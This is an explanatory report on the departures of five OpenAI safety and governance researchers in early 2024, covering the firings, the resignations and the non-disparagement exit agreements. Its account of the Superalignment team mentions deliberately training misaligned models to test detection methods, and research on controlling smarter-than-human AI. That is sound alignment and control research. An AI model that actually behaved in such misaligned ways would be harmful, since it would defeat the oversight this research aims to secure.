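# Departures of OpenAI safety and governance researchers, January to April 2024

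## Who left OpenAI's safety and governance teams between January and April 2024?

Five people who worked on AI safety or governance left OpenAI between February and April 2024. William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe resigned. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information.

OpenAI says its mission is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, in a way that benefits all of humanity. Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov had all worked on its Superalignment team, which looked for technical ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe were governance researchers who studied policy, forecasting, and who should oversee advanced AI and how.

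### The Superalignment team and the compute commitment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and then trains the model towards the answers they prefer. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that this method would stop working for systems much smarter than the people supervising them. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade and aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning them in four years.

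They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. First they needed a way to train a model on tasks that people find hard to grade. AI systems could help evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight), and the team would study how a model applies what it learns from human supervision to tasks nobody can supervise (generalisation). They also wanted to search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their techniques detected them.

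To back this up, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being the processing power of its specialised chips. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The actual size of the commitment is hard to determine. It was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold by 2027, the promised fifth would equal 2% of the new total. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), made much the same point and was puzzled that people thought the commitment was big.

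The schedule was just as vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it at the end. The wording of the pledge also didn't entitle the team to all of the compute, because OpenAI pledged it to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute.

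Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team that little in the first ten months and still kept its promise by 2027. Kahn's story appeared on 21 May 2024, after all five had left, so in April the public knew only about the promise.

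The team was small enough that even two or three departures would be a noticeable loss. Mowshowitz puts it at about 20 people, based on an interview with Leike, and Kahn at about 25 when it ended. Kokotajlo estimated in an interview with Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people across the company had worked on AGI safety before the year's departures.

The governance side is harder to describe because OpenAI never gave it a similar launch. Kokotajlo told Goldman that, as of 2022, the plan was for OpenAI and other developers to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template.

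### The board crisis

All five people left in the months after a fight over who ran the company. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest, and Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered both men jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday some 700 employees were also threatening to leave.

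Their open letter demanded Altman's return and the board's resignation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* puts the final count at 738 signatures from about 770 employees. Sutskever, who by then regretted his part, also signed. The company agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep his seat.

Altman returned as chief executive but not, at first, as a director. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion,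 but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The same day, the new board announced that Altman would rejoin it.

The lasting effect on the Superalignment team was the loss of Sutskever, though he remained an employee on paper until May. Kahn's sources say he never returned to work and did not direct the team after late November, contrary to reports that he kept leading it remotely. Leike was therefore running the team without him when the first of the five resigned.

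### The five people and their work

**William Saunders** worked at Google and at Ought, a research organisation, before joining OpenAI's alignment team in 2021. He first worked on critiques, a form of scalable oversight in which a language model helps a human judge evaluate a text by pointing out mistakes the judge might otherwise miss.

Saunders then turned to what goes on inside the models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. GPT-4 was given passages of text and a record of how strongly a neuron responded to each word, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron seemed to detect. It then predicted, from the explanation alone, how the neuron would respond to other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions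 matched the real responses. Saunders devised the first version of this simulation and scoring. In OpenAI's own summary, published under the same title, Leike, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation, and that the technique was a long way from exposing something like dishonesty.

By the time he left, Saunders managed a team of four, whose work led to the Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating why a small language model produced one word and not another. It identifies the components that contributed, gives an automatically written explanation of what activates each one, and traces the connections between them. OpenAI released it on 12 March 2024, almost four weeks after Saunders resigned. *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, 2024) lists him among its eleven contributors without identifying him as a former employee.

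**Leopold Aschenbrenner** graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked for the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, before joining OpenAI, according to McKay's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers for Alleged Leaking*. He was on the Superalignment team from its beginning, and the July 2023 announcement credits him as a contributor. **Pavel Izmailov**, also a researcher, had spent time on the team but was working on reasoning by April 2024. NE Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models*, a repost of a news report, cites an unnamed person who said OpenAI had moved him off the team before he left.

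The two were among the co-authors of "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", the December 2023 paper that presented the team's first results. People will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. No such system existed, so the researchers used a weak model in place of human supervisors. They trained GPT-4 on the imperfect answers of a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, though not as well as when it learned from correct answers. Kahn describes this as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, which overstates the result. The experiment tested whether a strong model can learn a task from poor supervision, but it did not test whether anyone could restrain a model that did not comply.

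**Daniel Kokotajlo** had been a philosophy PhD student and worked at AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two research groups concerned with the future of AI. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasting how soon AGI might arrive and what would follow.

**Cullen O'Keefe** was research lead on policy frontiers. He had spent four and a half years in policy and legal roles at the company, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*, and later became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. Mowshowitz leaves him off a list of departed safety researchers because his work was further from safety research in the narrow sense.

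### When they left, and when anyone could tell

| Person | Role | Date and manner of exit | Date and route by which it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Manager of a team of four, Superalignment | Resigned 15 February 2024 | Around early May 2024, in his own forum post |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, Superalignment | Fired on or before 11 April 2024 | 11 April 2024, news report |
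| Pavel Izmailov | Researcher on reasoning, earlier on Superalignment | Fired on or before 11 April 2024 | 11 April 2024, news report |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Resigned in April 2024, on or before the 18th | 18 April 2024, when forum users noticed |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Research lead, policy frontiers | Resigned in April 2024, exact day unknown | LinkedIn profile, exact day unknown |

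Most of these dates come from the discussion under Saunders's own announcement, which he posted as William_S on AI safety forums and where one commenter compiled a timeline of the departures. The post can be dated only roughly. One reader replied that Kokotajlo had quit "last month", which puts the reply in May, and by 15 May the press was mentioning Saunders too.

Saunders left first, but his exit became public only about eleven weeks later, the latest of those with a known public date. The press reported the firings at once. The technology news site The Information, which broke the story, called them "among the first staffing changes" to surface since Altman regained his board seat, and Silicon UK repeated the point. That was accurate, but Saunders had resigned eight weeks earlier and the press had not reported it. People who read the same forums as Kokotajlo knew he had left, and O'Keefe's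 LinkedIn page showed his departure. At the end of April, an ordinary newspaper reader could have learned of two dismissals over an alleged leak, but little about the other three departures in that ten-week period.

The delay also caused confusion about the dates once people noticed the departures. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces a 15 May post in which the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had all departed "over the last week or so". By then Kokotajlo had been gone for almost four weeks, if not longer, and Saunders for three months.

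None of the lists that reporters and commentators compiled that spring dates an exit to January. The news site Vox counted at least seven safety departures since November 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* names Sutskever, Leike and the five people in the table. Both counts are minimums, so they may have missed someone who left quietly, as Saunders did.

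Ryan Lowe may also have left between January and April 2024. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI since November 2019 and was a research manager there, according to The Org's *Ryan Lowe*. Mowshowitz adds him to a list of safety researchers who had left in the six months to mid-May 2024, but neither source dates his exit. He could instead have left in late 2023 or the first half of May, so he is not in the table.

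### The May resignations

The period ends on 14 May 2024, when Sutskever announced he was leaving and Leike followed within hours, posting only "I resigned". Leike gave his reasons on 17 May. The same day, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and told its remaining members they would move to other groups. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the company's alignment research.

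## Why were Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov fired?

OpenAI accused both men of leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said he would have received only a warning if he had not already been warned over a memo about the company's security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. There is no public account of what Izmailov allegedly leaked.

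### The report of 11 April 2024

Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo broke the story for The Information, attributing it to one person with knowledge of the situation. They wrote that it was "not clear what information the two fired staffers leaked", and the paragraphs that set out the allegation don't identify a recipient either. The report is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI fired the two men and gave leaking as the reason, but not that either of them leaked anything. Aschenbrenner has since confirmed that OpenAI fired him and gave leaking as the reason.

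Some later reports were more specific about the leak. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cited The Information for the claim that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked information to journalists. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov* made the same claim about both men, but omitted "allegedly" for Izmailov. Neither Aschenbrenner's account nor OpenAI's published replies to it mention a leak to journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* speculated, based on the two men's fields of work, that the leak might have concerned Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project.

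Silicon UK wrote that the firings followed an internal investigation. This may have been a misreading of The Information's report, which opens by describing the investigation into Altman. However, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI did investigate him.

### The security memo

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a friend of his. Patel's interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, is by far the most detailed account of either firing, but it is one-sided, and Aschenbrenner was launching an essay series and an investment firm at the time. He was free to talk because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, giving up close to a million dollars in equity.

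In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief with a copy could run the model without paying to develop it. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, and says most of them found it helpful.

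A few weeks later, after what he calls a major security incident, Aschenbrenner sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then apparently "hassled leadership about security". Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and HR gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR representative also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

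He is the only source for that remark. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times story reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes what may be part of the background: federal and California law prevents OpenAI from barring employees because of their nationality. An HR department might well be nervous about a memo that seemed to cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues. Whether this memo did so is impossible to judge without its text.

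The warning itself is more important. The board existed to keep OpenAI to its mission, and its members would probably want to know about weak protection against theft. Patel made this argument in the interview, but allowed that the company might fairly object to an employee going outside the chain of command. Aschenbrenner doesn't say which month he sent the memo, so it could have reached the old board or the one that replaced it after the board crisis.

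### The brainstorming document

The alleged leak involved a separate document. A couple of months after the Superalignment announcement, so probably around September 2023, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the path to AGI. He shared the document with three outside researchers for feedback, which he says was normal at OpenAI at the time.

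Before sharing the Google Doc, Aschenbrenner checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but it didn't work for people outside the company. He shared the document from his OpenAI email account, which he cites as a sign that he was not trying to hide anything.

After he was fired, Aschenbrenner and others pressed OpenAI to say what in the document was confidential. By his account, the company objected to a line that mentioned planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He answered that the planning horizon was not sensitive because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team four years, which ran to 2027, and Altman often said similar things in public. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* repeats this defence but places the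 four-year goal in a "Preparedness document", while Aschenbrenner was talking about the Superalignment announcement.

His answer is only partly convincing. The announcement set a deadline for solving a research problem and said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. An outsider could not have learned from it that anyone at OpenAI was planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. The part about not setting timelines for preparedness might also have described internal planning that OpenAI had never discussed in public.

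Even so, it's hard to see what harm the line could have done in the hands of three safety researchers, or how it would have helped a competitor. If it was the most sensitive thing in the document, the leak was minor. But readers have only Aschenbrenner's description of the document and of the company's objection to it.

### The investigation and the other charges

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI called Aschenbrenner in to talk with a lawyer. He says the conversation quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and AGI, how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis.

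Aschenbrenner was one of the few who had not signed the employee letter. He thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. He says he felt pressure to sign.

After the interview, OpenAI talked to a couple of his colleagues and then fired him. It had also gone through all the digital records of his time at the company. If his account is accurate, the investigation went far beyond one shared document. A lawyer looking for the source of a leak could have had good reason to ask about the board crisis, when a lot of inside information reached the press, but the question about a whole team's loyalty is harder to explain that way.

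It is also unclear what prompted the investigation. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found the alleged leak when it searched his records, which suggests that it began investigating him for some other reason. But he also says that during the investigation he could not at first remember who had received the document, so the investigators must have known about it, or at least asked about sharing of that kind, before the investigation ended.

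OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of being unforthcoming, because he remembered only that he had discussed the document's ideas with some outside researchers. He says he forgot the rest because the document was more than six months old, had taken him a day and had seemed unimportant.

OpenAI also objected to how Aschenbrenner engaged on policy. He had told a couple of outside researchers, including one at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. The company cited a direct message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. He says he was discussing this view with many people in the field and considered doing so well within OpenAI's norms.

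Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner said it meant the warning he had received for sharing it. When Patel later conflated the memo with the leak, Aschenbrenner said the leak allegation was only about the brainstorming document.

In the interview, Aschenbrenner called the memo "a major reason" for his dismissal. His account suggests that sharing the document was a minor offence that got him fired because the memo already counted against him. Later summaries often lose this distinction. Transformer's headline says he was fired for raising security concerns to the board, though the article also covers the shared document. Goldman's 2025 profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*, says he argued that the memo was the real reason.

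### What he conceded, and what colleagues remember

Aschenbrenner says that he "ruffled some feathers", was probably annoying at times about security and could have been more politically savvy. He had also pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments, and had questioned whether OpenAI should build core infrastructure for AGI in partnership with authoritarian governments. He accepts that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him, and thinks it would have been reasonable for the company to tell him that they disagreed on important issues and that it was time to part ways.

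A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman it was alarming how ready Aschenbrenner was to be "astringent at meetings" and to anger his superiors, and a former employee called him a bit abrasive. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, remembered him more warmly. Aaronson had proposed marking ChatGPT's output so that people could identify AI-written text, and the proposal had been languishing until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it.

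Goldman also reports a more serious allegation from two people, who told her they had overheard Aschenbrenner at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny this through spokespeople, and Goldman writes that the alleged conversation had nothing to do with the firing.

His manner makes it plausible that the leadership found him difficult and stopped trusting him, and that the document then gave them grounds to fire him. But OpenAI had promoted him only a few months earlier, and he recalls that Sutskever supported the promotion and said the company was lucky to have him. That counts a little against this third explanation if it means he had long been on his way out, although Sutskever was his ally and had lost his own board seat in November 2023.

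### OpenAI's denial, and whether both sides can be right

OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024. In July, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work, including those about its security.

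In the quoted statement, she neither confirms nor disputes that HR warned him, that the brainstorming document was the alleged leak, or that a lawyer asked about loyalty. Goldman writes that the company also disagreed with his claims about the circumstances of his departure, which goes further than the words the Times printed.

Both sides may be telling the truth. Suppose HR warned Aschenbrenner for going over his managers' heads with the memo, and OpenAI later treated the shared document as a second offence. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it fired him for leaking and not for his opinions on security. He could truthfully say that he would have kept his job if he had not already been warned over the memo.

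But the two accounts are compatible only if OpenAI's denial covers the content of Aschenbrenner's concerns and not his decision to take them to the board. Goldman paraphrases the denial as covering the concerns he raised internally, "including to the board". If the company meant that, and if someone did tell Aschenbrenner that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, the two accounts contradict each other.

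The written warning would settle much of this, because it should state what he had done wrong. So would a dismissal letter or notes from the meeting at which OpenAI fired him. Neither he, in the interview, nor OpenAI, in its published statements, quotes from the warning or any letter.

A warning usually makes a later offence worse because the employee has ignored it. But Aschenbrenner does not date his warning, so he may have shared the brainstorming document before he received it. If so, he had not ignored the warning, and counting it against him would look much more like punishment for the memo.

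Comparable cases would also help test his claim that the memo made the difference. He says employees shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time. If OpenAI searched other employees' files, found similar documents and only warned the people who wrote them, that would support his claim. If it fired others with clean records for the same thing, that would weaken it. He says a few dozen former colleagues reacted to the story with "that's insane", but they were responding to his version of it.

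### The theft from OpenAI's messaging system

OpenAI's denial appeared in a New York Times story that was mainly about a hack. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Executives told staff at an April 2023 meeting and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

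The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast. Morris went further in a summary for Fortune, writing that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo. This breach appears to have been the major security incident in Aschenbrenner's account.

The dates of the hack and the incident Aschenbrenner described don't match. Aschenbrenner says the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote an internal memo, so he must already have been working at OpenAI. But Bourgeois said the hack was one "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". Aschenbrenner describes himself as part of the initial Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023, three months after the staff meeting about the hack. A footnote to Patel's transcript also says that an item once linked at this point in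 the interview was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but doesn't identify either.

The most likely explanation is that there were two incidents and the Times treated them as one. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the Star's shorter copy of the Times story, leaves out Bourgeois's remark about when he joined, so its readers could not have noticed the problem.

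The hack therefore doesn't corroborate his story. OpenAI's reply doesn't refute it either, because it addressed an incident that he apparently wasn't talking about. The same is true of a spokesperson's separate statement, in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that OpenAI had fixed the underlying issue and informed its board and employees in 2023. The incident that prompted him to contact the board remains unidentified.

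### Pavel Izmailov

Almost everything known about Izmailov's dismissal comes from The Information's single source, who said that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking. Aschenbrenner does not mention him in describing his own firing, and Bourgeois's statement was only about Aschenbrenner. Nothing public connects Izmailov to the brainstorming document or the security memo, although the two men had worked on the same team, co-written a paper, and been reported fired in the same story. Izmailov may have faced a different accusation.

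Izmailov does not discuss his dismissal in his public profiles. On his website, he says only that he previously worked on reasoning and the alignment of superintelligent AI at OpenAI. His speaker biography for a 2025 workshop, *Keynote 6*, is just as brief about his time there, but credits him with contributing to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, after he had left. In *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated*, Turck (2026) interviewed him about his path to the Superalignment team and the cultures of OpenAI and Anthropic. The episode's published outline does not list the dismissal.

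Izmailov went to Anthropic, a competing AI company, where he contributed to the models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. The Org's *Pavel Izmailov* lists him at OpenAI until May 2024 and at Anthropic from that month. This seems inconsistent with a firing reported on 11 April, unless his formal employment ended later or the directory is slightly wrong. In autumn 2025 he became an assistant professor at New York University while remaining a researcher at Anthropic. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, listed both OpenAI and Anthropic among his former workplaces when it introduced him.

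## Why did William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe leave?

Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave as AGI approached. Saunders gave no reason when he announced his exit, but said much the same later in 2024. O'Keefe wrote that he would keep working towards safe AGI independently, and made no complaint about the company.

Saunders's early silence is hard to interpret because OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatening them with the loss of their equity if they refused.

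### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo wrote on his profile page on the forum LessWrong that he quit OpenAI due to "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around ...". He had told his team nearly the same thing in an email, which The New York Times later reported.

This was a prediction about OpenAI's future conduct, though Kokotajlo thought that future was close. According to the Times, his forecasting work at the company convinced him that AGI would arrive by 2027 and would very probably do catastrophic harm. He personally urged Altman to "pivot to safety" by having OpenAI spend more time on guardrails and less on making its models smarter, but the company did not make that change.

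Kokotajlo explained his departure more fully to Vox in May, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. He said he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, according to an excerpt in the forum thread *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. He said he and many colleagues slowly realized that it would not, and he gradually lost trust in the leadership.

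In August 2024 Kokotajlo co-signed a letter to California's governor criticising OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a state bill to regulate advanced AI. The Decoder reported that the signatories said they had resigned because they "lost trust" that the company would develop its AI safely, honestly and responsibly. The complaint about honesty was new. Kokotajlo may have felt that way in April, but by August the dispute over the exit agreement had given him another reason to raise it.

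He doesn't point to a particular incident in any of these statements. He could not have described one freely, since he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. But he also doesn't seem to have planned to reveal anything specific when he left. In a thread in *simeon_c's Shortform*, he wrote that he had wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention".

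### William Saunders

When Saunders announced his resignation under the name William_S, he described his work and gave the date he left. One reader asked what had made him resign and why he was announcing it now. Another asked about his motivation for posting, and he replied "No comment."

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* treats Saunders's reply as his answer to why he quit. In the thread, however, the reply follows the question about the post. Saunders apparently declined to explain the announcement and did not answer the question about his resignation.

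In July 2024, William Saunders told the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz why he had resigned. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that Saunders had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI's path was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. He said he left because he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI".

Saunders explained that many Titanic passengers died because the ship didn't have enough lifeboats, though people may have called it unsinkable. Apollo also had big problems, but on Apollo 13 NASA had enough redundancy to adapt and bring the crew home. His complaint was therefore mainly about how well OpenAI was preparing for things to go wrong.

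When Business Insider pointed out that Apollo had its own safety failures, Saunders replied by email that nobody could develop AGI, or any new technology, with zero risk. He said he wanted the company to take "all possible reasonable steps" to prevent the risks, which is a more modest demand than the Titanic comparison suggests.

On the podcast he also accused OpenAI of putting "newer, shinier products" first. Leike had complained about "shiny products" when explaining his resignation in May, so Saunders may have picked up the phrase from him. The interview is decent evidence of what troubled Saunders, but he might have put it differently in February.

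William Saunders testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, introduced him as someone who resigned because he was concerned that OpenAI was not adequately preparing for the systems it was trying to build (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). In his written testimony, Saunders said he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony*).

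Saunders decided to leave in February, so some of what he later told the senators cannot explain his departure. He discussed the end of the Superalignment team, which came in May, and o1, which OpenAI announced a few days before the hearing.

Saunders's complaint about security is different because he described what he had seen as an employee. He said there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This supports Aschenbrenner's general complaint about security, although the two had worked on the same team and may have discussed it.

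Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get resources. He did not say in his written testimony whether his own group of four had lacked resources. He thought AGI was plausible within three years and doubted the company would be ready, but he believed the whole industry had the same incentive to rush. He asked Congress for independent oversight and legal protection for whistleblowers.

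### Cullen O'Keefe

O'Keefe wrote that he was still pursuing "safe and beneficial AGI, but now in an independent role", according to Gizmodo. He moved to the Institute for Law & AI, whose staff page now lists him as managing director of research and head of its Legal Frontiers team.

O'Keefe's move looks like a natural step from his legal and policy work at OpenAI. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2019, and according to his Lawfare biography, his research since leaving the company has dealt with the legal problems of general-purpose AI, including risks to public safety and the rule of law. He may have wanted independence because he distrusted OpenAI, or because he wanted to choose his own projects or advise governments without representing a company.

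He also said he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI", as quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, so the exit agreement doesn't explain why he made no complaint. There is no good reason to count his departure as a protest.

### The exit agreement

OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity they could sell only at occasional company-hosted sales called tender offers. Many employees received more of their compensation in units than in salary.

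The paperwork they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their equity units, including vested ones. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* quotes an account in which employees said they had given the line about the release little thought.

When they left, OpenAI sent them a much broader agreement. Anyone who signed it agreed not to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, investors or suppliers, and to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Signers also accepted liability for all damages if they broke the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from around the end of May 2024, reproduces these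 clauses.

Piper (2024) revealed the exit agreement on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it, so former employees who had signed could not give it as their reason for staying silent.

It is less clear how much the contract prohibited. The forum post interpreted the promise not to interfere as covering almost anything that might damage OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, replied that it was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and the posters conceded that he might be right. Either way, few people would want to test the wording in court with millions of dollars at stake.

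Documents that Vox published on 22 May show that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign its exit papers. In two cases it gave them seven days. When one asked for another week to review the papers, a representative repeated the deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, the company said that not signing "could impact your equity". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

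One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would not be allowed to sell them at future tender offers, which could have left him with equity that was worth a great deal on paper but that he had no way to sell.

The incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI this power. They also let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", cut the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. If that clause applied to Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, signing would not have fully protected their equity.

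### Who refused, and what it cost them

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told forum users that the equity he gave up was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he found it hard to value. TIME (2024) put the amount at about $2 million. Aschenbrenner said his own refusal cost him about half as much.

It's less certain that Kokotajlo lost the money for good. OpenAI later told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units, whether or not they had signed, which implies that he still had his. But he expected to lose them when he refused to sign. His willingness to give them up is strong evidence that he cared about being able to criticise the company, but weaker evidence that his criticisms were correct.

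### What Altman knew, and the release of former staff

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. On 18 May Altman repeated that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity", but admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He said he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and that he was embarrassed.

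The first part of Altman's statement may well be true. Vox reported threats to cancel equity, but no case in which OpenAI did so. That is little reassurance, because OpenAI would never have to carry out a threat that persuaded people to sign. OpenAI could also have stopped someone from selling their units without contradicting Altman's statement.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. He had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, around the time Kokotajlo left. Kwon had signed a separation letter requiring people to sign the release to keep their vested units.

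Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. A chief executive can sign papers without reading them closely, so his signature alone doesn't prove that he knew. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, told the court that Altman had lied about how much he knew of the exit agreements.

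Within a week of Piper's first story, OpenAI promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that the company was releasing most of its former employees, and quoted OpenAI as saying it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units".

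A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout*, another forum thread, suspected that OpenAI had not released prominent safety researchers from their non-disparagement agreements, and that they would be unable to say so. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the change had all since been released, and that others had also confirmed it. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the message, apart from people with mutual agreements, such as Sutskever.

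Her evidence is better than the suspicion, but the agreement made even the release hard to confirm. One person who received the email was still unsure whether he could admit the agreement had existed, and asked HR for permission before mentioning it.

### What early silence can tell us

Suppose two people leave OpenAI, one because he thinks it is reckless and the other because he is tired. If both sign the agreement, neither criticises the company or explains why he left. An outsider can therefore learn very little from their silence, and it would be a mistake to assume either that they were content or that each was hiding a grievance.

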